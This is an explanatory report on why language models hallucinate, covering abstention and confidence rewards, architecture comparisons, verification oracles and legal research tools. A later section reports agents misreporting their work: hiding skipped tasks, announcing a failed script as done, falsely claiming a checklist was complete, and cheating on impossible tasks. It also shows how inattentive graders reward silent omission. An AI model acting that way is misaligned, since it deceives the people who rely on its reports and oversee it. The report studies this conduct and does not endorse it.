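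The models also abstained mostly on questions they would otherwise have got wrong. If Llama had abstained at random on 45% of the questions, it would have lost about 19 of the binary version's 43 right answers per 100 questions, but it lost about four. Qwen was less precise, losing about 10 compared with 23 under random abstention.

One rule can teach a model both to answer and to abstain because the algorithm compares several responses to the same question. When a group contains a wrong answer and an abstention, the three-valued reward gives the abstention a higher score, while the binary reward gives both the same low score. When it contains a right answer and an abstention, the right answer scores higher under both rewards.

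Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty. Their reward is +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −λ for an error, and they trained a separate model for each value of λ. Here are the results for Qwen3 1.7B on medical multiple-choice questions:

| Penalty (λ) | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of those answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.1% | 49.9% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 31.9% | 21.9% | 46.2% | 59% |
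| 2 | 15.9% | 5.2% | 78.9% | 76% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 0.9% | 92.8% | 87% |

The answers became much more reliable, but very few remained. The trade-off was better in mathematics. With a slightly larger model, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers on competition problems from 11.4% to 6.3%, while right answers fell by less than one percentage point.

To see why, Mohamadi and colleagues took the questions that the λ = 1 models declined and checked how the λ = 0 models did on them. In mathematics, the λ = 0 model got 34% of the declined problems right, compared with 88% of all problems. In medicine, it got 38% of the declined questions right, compared with 50% overall, so the medical abstentions were only slightly better than random. The medical model was also smaller, so the subject may not account for the whole difference.

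The models' written reasoning hints at what the reward changed. On one hard logic puzzle, the model trained without a penalty wrote that it was probably stuck but still gave a wrong answer. The model trained with a penalty of λ = 1 got stuck similarly and answered "I don't know". The first model gave wrong answers in 48% of its attempts at the puzzle, and the second in 8%. This is what the incentive explanation predicts, because the difficulty was already visible in the text and the new reward made it affect the answer.

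### Making honest confidence the best policy

A model that only answers or abstains hides how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer together with a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. A model loses the most when it is certain and wrong.

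Suppose the answer has a probability *p* of being right. The average deduction is then

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model's choice of *q* doesn't affect the last term, and the term before it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. The model therefore loses least on average when it reports its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, reporting 60% loses 0.24 on average and reporting 100% loses 0.40. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

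The Brier score also removes any incentive to give an answer the model knows is wrong and report zero confidence, even though that forecast would be perfect. When the model honestly reports its confidence *p*, its average reward is *p*², so the answer most likely to be right always earns the highest average reward. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, doesn't always remove this incentive. At *p* = 0.5, it deducts an average of 0.69 from an answer that earns an average of only 0.5 for correctness, so the model would earn more from a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns exactly 0.

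Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on questions that came with supporting paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Accuracy was nearly the same under the new reward (62.1%) as under a binary reward (63.0%). But the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 3 percentage points under the new reward and 37 under the binary reward.

The model was well calibrated on these questions but not good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (its AUROC was 0.69). In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model at about that level had to withhold half of its correct answers to get its errors down to 5%. Showing a confidence figure with each answer at least lets the user decide which ones to disregard.

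### When a model abstains on everything

Rewarding abstention can also lead a model to stop answering altogether. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B with the same three-valued reward on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. In one configuration, the model quickly reached 100% abstention and never recovered.

The cause is how a common training algorithm, GRPO, turns rewards into updates. It takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. In a group of seven wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention gets +2.65 and each wrong answer gets −0.38, so training makes abstention much more likely. Gao and colleagues found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions dominated early learning about when to abstain. The model uses the same weights for every question, so it can also start abstaining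 on questions it could have answered. Once a group contains only abstentions, every answer has the same reward, so the updates are zero and learning stops.

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides the size of the penalty. In the group above, the updates would be the same if the penalty for an error were 9 points instead of 1, because the division cancels the difference. That probably explains an odd result in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026). With the reward for errors set at −1, raising the abstention reward from −1 to −0.9 caused a sudden jump in abstention, but raising it further, up to 0, did not produce progressively more cautious models.

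When answers become rare, the same calculation can change the threshold for answering. If a group has seven abstentions and one answer, the answer gets +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. Answering is then rewarded on average whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Abstention as an Action* that the threshold should be 82% with a penalty of 4.5.

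Developers often add a second penalty during training for drifting too far from the original model, which usually answers most questions. Che and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail to prevent a collapse in which the model almost never answers. If σ is the model's probability of answering, both the push from the reward and the pull back toward the original model contain the factor σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. So the pull that should restore the answers weakens along with the push that suppressed them. Meanwhile the average reward rises toward zero, because a model that never answers never loses points, and the training curve looks like steady progress.

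The proof assumes that answering everything would lose points on average, and that the model uses the same limited measure of confidence to decide whether to answer each question. Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, real language models stopped answering questions they could still solve. To prevent this, they make the model always report a confidence, train that report with a proper scoring rule and apply the threshold only after training.

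Abstaining on almost every question can be a sensible response to a high penalty for wrong answers. With λ = 10, Mohamadi and colleagues' medical model abstained on 99.6% of the questions. That penalty makes answering worthwhile only above a 91% chance of being right, and none of their medical models was right on more than 87% of the questions it answered. On logic puzzles, the model trained with λ = 20 also abstained on everything, but that was a training failure, because the λ = 10 model would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle under the λ = 20 penalty.

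### Two repairs

Gao and colleagues give abstentions a reward of +1 if no answer in the group is right. If at least one is right, abstentions get −1, the same as errors. Training begins with a stage in which half of the questions use an ordinary binary reward, so that the model learns to answer before it learns to abstain. *TIAR* (2026) likewise adjusts the abstention reward according to how often the model's attempts at a question succeed.

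| Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |

KARL answers more questions correctly and makes fewer errors than the original model, which is the comparison Gao and colleagues emphasize. But its caution still lost about 14 right answers per 100 questions compared with the binary reward. KARL's rule is also strange for legal work. One lucky answer in a group makes abstention score as badly as an error, which encourages the model to guess on questions it usually gets wrong.

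He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, instead stop dividing by the standard deviation. They want a single model to follow whatever accuracy target *p* the user puts in the prompt. Their basic reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*p*/(1 − *p*) for an error. Without the division, very high targets would dominate training, since the penalty for an error is 9 points at *p* = 0.9 and 99 points at *p* = 0.99. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − *p*)^*b* and raise *b* gradually from 0 to 1. This reduces the large penalties without changing the threshold for answering.

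An earlier method that used GRPO to train on many targets produced a model whose behavior did not change with the target. With the new method, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained more often as the accuracy target in the prompt rose from 10% to 90%. Its abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The target therefore did control the model's behavior, although accuracy was still well short of 90% at the highest target.

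### Caution on unfamiliar subjects

A law firm would need the model's caution to carry over to questions unlike those in its training, and the evidence that it does is mixed. Wei and colleagues trained Llama only on CRAG, but its wrong answers on Natural Questions also fell, from 49% to 31%, with almost no loss of right answers. Gao and colleagues used the same three-valued reward on the same model, but trained it on Natural Questions and tested it on biomedical questions. Wrong answers fell from 44% to 4%, but right answers also fell, from 56% to 39%. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model abstained 28% of the time and lost 11 percentage points of accuracy. KARL avoided most of these losses.

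Training a model to report its confidence also carries over imperfectly to new tests. On six tests that Damani and colleagues didn't train on, the gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, much smaller than the 46 points under a binary reward. But a model with a 21-point gap might say it is 80% confident and be right 59% of the time.

He and colleagues saw too little caution on some new questions. On a version of SimpleQA, their 4-billion-parameter model fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points, almost the same as a model trained with a binary reward. It abstained more often, but most of the answers it still gave were wrong. He and colleagues attributed errors on such tests mainly to missing facts, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a model should abstain when it lacks a fact. Their training data consisted of mathematics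 problems and questions with passages attached, which may have done little to teach the model to recognize when it lacked a fact. To reduce invented cases, a developer would probably have to include questions about cases in the training.

### An abstention is not an answer

In the landlord memo, a model trained with a better reward might write "I found no case on this point" instead of citing *Harrow*. The lawyer would avoid an embarrassing hearing but would still need a case. Llama's results on CRAG show the same limit. The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by 28 per 100 questions, and right answers also fell slightly.

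Rewards can sometimes bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't use, though they can't bring out facts it never learned, such as a particular court decision. The binary reward raised Llama's accuracy on biomedical questions from 56% to 66%, even though the training contained none of those questions. The model presumably had most of the relevant facts already.

Supplying the information and changing the reward work well together. When Llama received retrieved documents with the CRAG questions, it got 49% right and 44% wrong before training with the three-valued reward, and 57% right and 19% wrong afterward. Without the documents, the trained model left many questions unanswered.

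### Can a reward teach a transformer when to abstain?

In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the new abstentions replaced about ten wrong answers for every right one, with no change to the architecture. This refutes the strong form of Ackermann and Emanuilov's claim that a transformer can't learn when "I don't know" is appropriate. If they were right, the abstentions would have replaced right and wrong answers alike. The models were small, but one counterexample is enough to disprove a claim about all transformers.

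The evidence doesn't rule out a weaker version of the claim, in which a model learns which kinds of question it tends to fail, such as those about obscure people, without detecting whether it knows a particular fact. The excessive caution on biomedical questions fits this explanation. But the effect of training on CRAG carried over to other factual questions and even to school mathematics, where Llama's wrong answers fell from 16% to 13%, which suggests that the models learned something more general. This is plausible because researchers have found internal signals of unfamiliarity in similar models. Even a rough ability to identify risky questions would have prevented many invented citations.

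The experiments are weaker evidence about writing a whole legal memo, because they all used questions with known answers, which a program or another model could mark as right or wrong. A memo contains dozens of claims, and the model would have to decide which to make, which to qualify and which to leave out. Llama also still answered 16% of the CRAG questions wrongly after training with the three-valued reward. Some of those answers are probably false associations, which this kind of training does little to prevent.

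## What happens when the architecture changes or an outside check is added?

Changing the reward made transformers much more willing to abstain. The opposite test changes the architecture and keeps the training text and reward the same. Researchers have run only a few such tests on closely matched models, which are small by current standards.

### Other designs with similar training text

The main alternatives to the transformer are state-space models, hybrids and diffusion language models. A state-space model keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, called the state, and updates it with each new token instead of looking back at every earlier one. In simplified form, the new state is *Ah* + *Bx*, where *h* is the old state, *x* represents the new token, and *A* and *B* are learned matrices. A hybrid combines state-space or similar layers with attention layers. A diffusion language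 model starts with a passage of blanks and fills them in over many steps, not necessarily from left to right.

Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, compared five pairs of models trained on the same text with the same tokens. Each pair had a Pythia model, which uses attention, and a Mamba state-space model of about the same size. The largest pair, with 2.8 billion parameters each, answered 200 SimpleQA questions. Each model got three right, and both gave false answers to 182 of the same questions. The finite-data explanation predicts this kind of match, but a difference would be hard to detect with scores so close to zero. Neither model had post-training, so the result is also weak evidence about assistants.

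Two studies compared the accuracy of larger models on factual questions. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) reports the scores for the 8-billion-parameter models, and *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports those for the Olmo models.

| Models | Test | Transformer | State-space | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 3.5 trillion training tokens | Natural Questions | 15.2 | 17.2 | 17.3 |
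| | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 35.5 | 35.7 | 38.7 |
| Olmo, 7 billion parameters, 6 trillion training tokens | Natural Questions | 32.5 | – | 34.8 |
| Olmo after training on reasoning examples | PopQA (rare facts) | 20.8 | – | 25.1 |
| Olmo after preference training | PopQA | 20.7 | – | 21.0 |

The hybrids did slightly better every time. The Olmo hybrid also needed 49% fewer training tokens to match the transformer on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. So architecture affects how much a model learns from a given amount of text, which finite data alone doesn't explain. But the gains are at most about four points, and all these models still miss most questions on Natural Questions and PopQA. The largest gain is the least certain, because the hybrid's reasoning examples included some extra data on using tools.

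Pure state-space models are worse than transformers at copying exact details from a long prompt. When the prompt was a phone book, an 8-billion-parameter transformer could copy out the right number almost every time, up to the 4,096 tokens it had trained on. The state-space models began to fail at about 500 tokens, often giving a number that shared several digits with the right one. Similar errors would matter in legal work, because a citation with one wrong digit in the page number would be hard to spot.

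*Do Robot Snakes Dream like Electric Sheep?* (Huang, Parthasarathi and colleagues, 2024) reports a much broader comparison, with 20 tasks and models of up to 70 billion parameters. Neither transformers nor the other architectures hallucinated more overall. Some differences on single tasks were huge. On PopQA, for example, the transformer Falcon scored 17.5 and its state-space counterpart scored 0.7. However, most of these models had different training data.

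To control for that, Huang and colleagues took Llama 3 8B, replaced half of its attention layers with Mamba layers and trained the new layers. In another copy, they reset half of the attention layers and retrained them. The original model scored 48.1 on factual tasks, the version with Mamba layers 39.1 and the version with reset attention layers 39.0. Both versions became less accurate because they had lost trained layers, and the type of replacement layer made almost no difference.

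Diffusion models test LeCun's complaint about writing one token at a time. Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, compared Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, the ordinary model whose weights Dream started from. Of the factual questions each model attempted, Dream got 92.5% wrong and Qwen 89.1%. In a less closely matched comparison, the diffusion model LLaDA-8B got 95.1% wrong and Llama 3 8B got 85.9% wrong. Guo and Tan suspect that diffusion models do worse partly because they can't correct a token after filling it in. If so, a better method might help. Results are already mixed for diffusion models that describe pictures. According to *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), one such model named more objects that weren't in the picture than an ordinary model with the same training data, but another had the lowest rate of these errors among all the models tested.

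Ackermann and Emanuilov say a transformer has nothing that ties words to facts. These designs don't either, so the two researchers can reply that the comparisons don't count against their view. But then the fault lies in learning from text alone, and other architectures share it. A fair test would give two models the same text and the same rewards, build a store of facts into only one of them, and compare both wrong answers and abstentions. None of these studies did that, so the architecture explanation has much less experimental support than the phrase "architectural inevitability" suggests.

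### The Licensing Oracle

The experiment that its advocates rely on keeps the transformer and adds an outside check. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, built the check around a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Ohio River, has tributary, Wabash River". The system works as follows:

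1. It finds the facts in the graph that bear on the question and adds them to the prompt.
2. The language model writes an answer.
3. Another program turns each factual claim in the answer into a subject, a relation and an object.
4. The oracle looks for each claim in the graph. It also applies fixed rules, for example that a river's length must be positive and that a tributary must itself be a river.
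5. If every claim passes, the user sees the answer. If any claim fails, the user sees "I don't know".

The main dataset had 17,726 questions about US rivers, and a smaller one had 595 questions about which philosophers influenced which. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite answered 50.1% of the river questions correctly by itself and 89.5% with an ordinary document search. The system with the oracle reached 89.1%, and it never gave a false answer to a question that the graph couldn't support. The results for philosophers were almost the same.

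The zero follows largely from the design, since the oracle blocks any claim that isn't in the graph. The evaluation also assumed that step 3 never makes a mistake, which is optimistic for anything longer than a short answer. A language model supplied about 15% of the attributes in the graph, so the oracle could approve a false claim if the graph contained the same error. The paper also counts an abstention as appropriate whenever the graph doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true.

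In their rebuttal of OpenAI, Ackermann and Emanuilov argue that these results contradict the incentive explanation and that only an outside check can eliminate hallucination. The experiment shows that a checker that has the answers can stop false ones, but it doesn't rule out other methods. They also write that hallucination persists "even when incentives are removed", but they didn't remove any incentives. The models they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, had already been through their developers' post-training.

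A version of Gemma with 4 billion parameters was trained to abstain by replacing its wrong answers in the training examples with "I don't know". Only 57% of its abstentions were appropriate. But this method teaches a model to imitate examples and doesn't reward it for abstaining. Wei and colleagues did change the reward, and they got much better results with models that were not much larger.

A legal version of the oracle would have blocked *Harrow* if its database listed every real case. It might also have blocked the memo's conclusion, because no database contains the statement that this particular landlord must look for a new tenant, and the oracle can't yet check an inference that combines several facts.

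### Legal research with a search tool

Most legal research tools have no such gate. They use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. The model can still misread the passages or make claims they don't support.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli tested eight research systems on 317 questions about European data protection law and a national civil code. The share of answers with at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support ranged from 8% to 48%. The best system, GPT-5 with a keyword search, made such a claim in 20% of its answers about data protection, although only 1.5% of its individual claims had this problem. The rate per answer was much higher because each answer contained about 18 claims.

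The exact rates are uncertain. Counting only contradicted claims should give lower rates, but for the best system on the civil code it gives 16.6% instead of 8.3%, presumably because the two counts compare the answers with different texts.

*Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which commercial tools also hallucinated, on 17% to 33% of queries, although some vendors had advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. Those tools are now at least a generation old.

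Retrieval makes invented cases easier to avoid, but a model can still cite a real case for a claim it doesn't support. A public tracker that Demir consulted lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, and 933 of them include a real source that doesn't support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that even an accurately described real case must also have authority in the right jurisdiction and at the right date. If the landlord's building is in New York, a California decision about a similar lease isn't binding.

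Demir tested whether models notice when the correct holding is missing. In the standard test, CaseHOLD, a model reads a passage from a court opinion and picks which of five holdings the court attributed to the case it cited. Demir added a "none of these" option and replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 items with a similar one from another case. Six language models, mostly inexpensive ones on low reasoning settings, still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had scored 88% on the standard version, which always lists the correct holding, so abstaining could never earn a point. According to the incentive explanation, benchmarks of this kind make models unreliable.

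Retrieval can also bring in a passage that is wrong, and here architecture did make a difference. Sadi and colleagues put false statements, such as that Sydney is the capital of Australia, into short texts and asked about them 666 times. The largest Pythia model repeated the falsehood 650 times and the matching Mamba model 566 times. In the pair with 1.4 billion parameters, Pythia repeated it 648 times and Mamba 186 times. The gap remained when the researchers looked only at facts that both models knew.

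This is the clearest evidence in these comparisons that attention itself contributes to errors, though the two designs also differ in other ways. But Pythia's behavior may not have been a mistake, because the prompt included examples with instructions to answer only from the text. A lawyer who supplies the current statute likewise wants the model to use that text rather than an older version it has memorized.

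### A fact, a computation or a verdict

A tool can supply a fact that the model lacks, a computation that it can't do reliably, or a check on its answer. Researchers often report all three kinds of help as the success of one system, but they support different explanations of why the model is unreliable.

If supplying a missing fact corrects the answer, that supports the finite-data explanation. On the river questions, the document search alone raised accuracy by 39 points, and adding the oracle raised it no further. But if the training text already contained the fact many times, the more likely cause is that the model stored it poorly. The search method also matters. When Das and colleagues replaced the keyword search with one that matches passages by meaning, GPT-5's rate of faulty answers about data protection rose from 20% to 36%.

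When running a program corrects a model's answer, the model probably had the facts but couldn't carry out the steps reliably. This supports only a modest version of the architecture explanation, in which transformers need tools for long, exact calculations.

Verdicts from a checker that has the answers, such as the oracle, don't favor any of the explanations, so it is more informative to use a checker with no extra facts. Demir paired a language model with a "decision model", which is also built on a language model but gives a probability for each option instead of writing text. Both saw the same passage and options. Accepting an answer only when they agreed cut wrong citations by half but sent more items to a person.

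Demir then trained Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, to match a decision model's probabilities on 10,000 items, without telling it which answers were correct. It learned to abstain much as the decision model did and became well calibrated. The training didn't change the architecture or the information in the prompt, so this result fits the view that training can teach a transformer when to abstain. It also means that a second AI opinion can be more useful than it was for the trademark lawyer.

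Checkers of this kind are still far from fully reliable. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) inserted citation errors into excerpts from legal briefs and had AI agents look for them. An agent based on GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about 41% of its warnings were correct. It needed an average of 15 steps per excerpt, and all five models in the study did poorly on the subtler errors.

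## Why is work that is hard to check done worse?

Work is hard to check when no program can establish its quality and experts can judge it only slowly or disagree about it. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation, but it is harder to check whether a settlement offer is wise or a market analysis addresses the right questions. If training incentives explain the unreliability, models should do such work worse, because training can reward only the quality that a grader notices. Results from 2026 seem to fit this prediction, though several other causes could produce much the same pattern.

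### A famous proof and an ordinary research plan

In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that had been open for roughly nine decades, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it for 88 hours, and a computer checked the proof, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, so confident prose doesn't affect the result. People only have to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

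Two months later, OpenAI's own researchers were much less impressed by the agents they work with every day. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports that some said agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that needs close review. The researchers credited people with most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models, although one said its coding agent, Codex, had supplied key insights. They also thought they were still better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging code, data and scientific writing, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

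Training explains only part of this contrast, because a checker also helps after training by picking out one success from many failures. Suppose each of 10,000 independent attempts at a proof has a 0.1% chance of being right. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%, and the checker will find it. If 10,000 agents wrote business strategies with the same success rate, someone would have to read 10,000 plausible documents, and a random pick would be good one time in a thousand. So the proof shows that models can do work of the highest difficulty, but it is weak evidence about how reliable a single attempt is.

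Broader measurements don't settle the matter either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress sped up around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that tasks that are harder to check may not have had the same speedup. This warning reflects a lack of data rather than a measured slowdown, because Epoch had few suitable benchmarks outside programming and mathematics.

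### Work that only looks finished

The most detailed account of how agents fail at hard-to-check work is Ryan Greenblatt's April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. Greenblatt writes that agents oversell their results, play down problems, stop early and claim to have finished. This happens mostly on large or difficult tasks, outside standard software engineering, and where a program can't easily check the result.

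In one example, Greenblatt asked Anthropic's Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits, and to test the result. The model added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility.

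Another agent ran a script to set up new computers, saw error messages showing that the script had failed, and reported only that the task was done. A third wrote questions that were supposed to take several steps to answer, but the questions themselves contained the answer to one of the steps. The agent then showed a neatly formatted sample without mentioning the fault.

The parts the agent skipped were usually the harder ones, where it wasn't immediately obvious whether the agent had done the work. Greenblatt has the impression that models barely try on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing, though the reasons may be partly different.

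Greenblatt found that a checklist helped somewhat, as did a second AI that reviewed the work, though the reviewers sometimes accepted the first agent's misleading write-up. Greenblatt also added a program that kept the agent running until it stated that it had completed the whole checklist, but the agent sometimes stated this falsely. In the worst-affected cases, measures tailored to the problem resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another.

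### When silence scores better than an attempt

Greenblatt thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check tasks during reinforcement learning. For example, suppose a project has one difficult part, which the model gets right 30% of the time, and a grader deducts three points if that part is visibly wrong or missing.

| What the model does | Average deduction |
|---|---|
| Tries the difficult part | 2.1 points |
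| Skips it and says so | 3 points |
| Skips it silently, and the grader notices 20% of the time | 0.6 points |
| Skips it silently, and the grader always notices | 3 points |

With the inattentive grader, training favors skipping work without saying so, and admitting the omission does worst. Attempting the work becomes the best policy only if the grader catches more than 70% of omissions. A program that tests every part of the project catches all of them, so if the incentive explanation is right, agents should be more thorough on work that a program can check.

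A model that can't do the difficult part of a task will leave it undone whether or not the grader would notice, but it has a reason to hide the gap only if it is rewarded for looking finished.

### What does a model's admission prove?

When Greenblatt asked a model whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied at once that it hadn't. The agent that built the faulty questions also identified the problem as soon as Greenblatt asked if there were any issues. So the models could recognize these faults but didn't mention them until asked, which fits the incentive explanation well.

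But a model may not have been aware of the gap when it wrote its report. The question could have made it compare its work with the instructions for the first time. Leading questions are also a problem, since Greenblatt found that asking a model to look for issues sometimes convinced it that there must be one. A better test would ask models the same question after both complete and incomplete projects, and count how often they claim omissions that never happened.

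The essay also draws on only one person's experience, mostly with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Greenblatt often runs agents for long periods without supervision, on tasks near the limit of what they can do, and expects ordinary interactive programming to go much better. Other users told Greenblatt that Codex oversold its work less but was worse at loosely specified tasks. In many of the examples, Greenblatt couldn't tell how much of the problem was a bad habit and how much was an honest mistake.

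Context length also mattered. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before its 200,000-token context window filled up. Opus 4.6, which has a million-token window, tended to stop early at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Greenblatt suspects that training had penalized long answers or cut them off, which would again make reward the cause, but a model might also lose track of its instructions in such a long context.

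### Greenblatt's forecasts, eight months on

Greenblatt put the chance that this behavior would be greatly reduced within a year at about 70%, and the chance that it would virtually disappear at about 45%. Both forecasts are for tasks as demanding for future models as Greenblatt's tasks were for Opus. Greenblatt thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is hardly easier than doing it.

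In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, Anthropic called it the company's best-aligned model so far by a significant margin. Greenblatt guessed that it was only somewhat better aligned than earlier models. One reason was that it still cheated about 20% of the time on impossible tasks after clear instructions not to, much like earlier models. Another was that agents misbehave most near the limit of their abilities. A fixed set of tests therefore gets easier for each new model and can show an improvement that users with harder tasks don't see.

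Later reports suggest the problem had not gone away by autumn. The Center for AI Safety's July example of an attractive picture that concealed a crude 3D model closely resembles what Greenblatt describes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in November, OpenAI's researchers still found that apparently completed assignments could contain mistakes that took substantial work to correct. But neither source measured the behavior on the same kind of task before and after April, so they can't show whether it has become rarer.

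### A model that tries its best and is still wrong

One reply to Greenblatt's concerns is that, in AI safety research, a lack of ability may be a more serious problem than dishonesty. A careful reader can find skipped work by comparing the result with the instructions, but may never notice a subtle mistake underlying an honest, complete analysis, and the agent won't notice it either. Fixing the obvious dishonesty could then make matters worse, because people would trust the work more.

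This is a good objection to treating effort and honesty as the whole problem, because a model that always told the truth about its work could still recommend a bad legal strategy. It counts less clearly against the incentive explanation, since a developer who can't recognize a good strategy can't reward one. The shortage of reliable graders would then contribute to bad judgment as well as to low effort and dishonesty. Better rewards for honest reporting could fix overselling fairly quickly, since someone only has to compare the report with the work, but teaching good judgment would require graders who have it.

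### The simulacrum argument

*Simulacrum of Knowledge Work*, an essay that also appeared in April 2026, gives a popular version of the argument. Readers have always judged professional work partly by its surface, since typos, wrong dates and badly drawn charts suggest that the author was careless elsewhere too. Language models can produce a polished surface without the care that used to go with it, so these easily checked signals no longer work. According to the essay, this happens because training rewards text that is likely or that pleases a judge, whether or not it is true.

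Ethan Mollick made much the same observation about office reports in February 2024, when he wrote that any employee with an AI assistant can now produce a report that "checks all the boxes" without the underlying effort (quoted in Willison, 2024). Later that year, Andrej Karpathy called the reward models used in preference training "just a vibe check" and asked how anyone could give an objective reward for summarizing an article (also on Simon Willison's site).

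The essay is out of date as a description of training in 2026. Verifiable rewards test whether an answer is correct, at least in mathematics and programming. Feedback from use can also help. A coding agent usually runs the code it writes, so the session record shows what worked, and a developer can train the next model on such records.

Neither reply applies well to a market analysis. No program can test whether it works, and the client's reaction is another judgment of how good it looks. It may take years to learn whether the product sells, and by then many other things have affected the result. The essay's account of training therefore still applies reasonably well to the work that professionals find hardest to check.

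Its account of the past is less convincing, because a clean report was never good evidence of sound analysis. Consultants could produce polished nonsense long before language models. But readers could quickly reject a sloppy report, because sloppiness was good evidence of bad analysis.

Models could do the checking. Cunningham (2025) predicts in *LLM verification* that documents will come with a checklist showing that several models have verified their facts, logic, originality and readability, much as mathematicians and programmers already verify proofs and code. This seems promising for facts and logic. But to check originality, a model has to make the same kind of judgment that was hard for the writing model, and Greenblatt's experience suggests that a persuasive write-up can influence the verdict.

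### OpenAI's success rates point the other way

Checkability doesn't seem to be all that matters. If it were, agents should do better at writing code than at analysis, but OpenAI's estimates of how often its agents complete research work unaided show almost the opposite. The table combines figures from OpenAI, TechRadar and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows are broad categories and others are specific tasks, so they may overlap.

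| Type of work | Estimated success rate, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for running models | 25% |

Monitoring a training run and launching one are both fairly easy to check, since it is clear whether the run has started correctly. Their success rates still differ by 44 percentage points, so checkability explains very little of the difference. Launching a run probably requires more knowledge of the company's systems and more steps that have to go right.

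The high success rates for communication and analysis are harder to interpret. Code that fails usually produces an error message, while a weak analysis may be counted as a success because nobody notices its flaws. OpenAI's September charts also left out uncertain outcomes, according to The Rundown AI, and such outcomes are presumably more common in work that is hard to check. Suppose 100 analyses include 40 clear successes, 20 clear failures and 40 that nobody can judge. Leaving out the last 40 gives a success rate of 67%, although the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%.

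Researchers also choose which tasks to give to an agent. Infobae reports that OpenAI warned that changes in these choices may account for some of the rise since March. The choices also affect comparisons between types of work if researchers delegate only routine emails but hand over their most troublesome code.

So the figures neither refute nor support the incentive explanation. GDPval, the test of expert-written tasks, has the same problem. Models did well there on documents that only people could grade, but this could be because models write good reports or because the experts who compared them missed some of the faults, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores.

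### Missing context, scarce examples and vague requests

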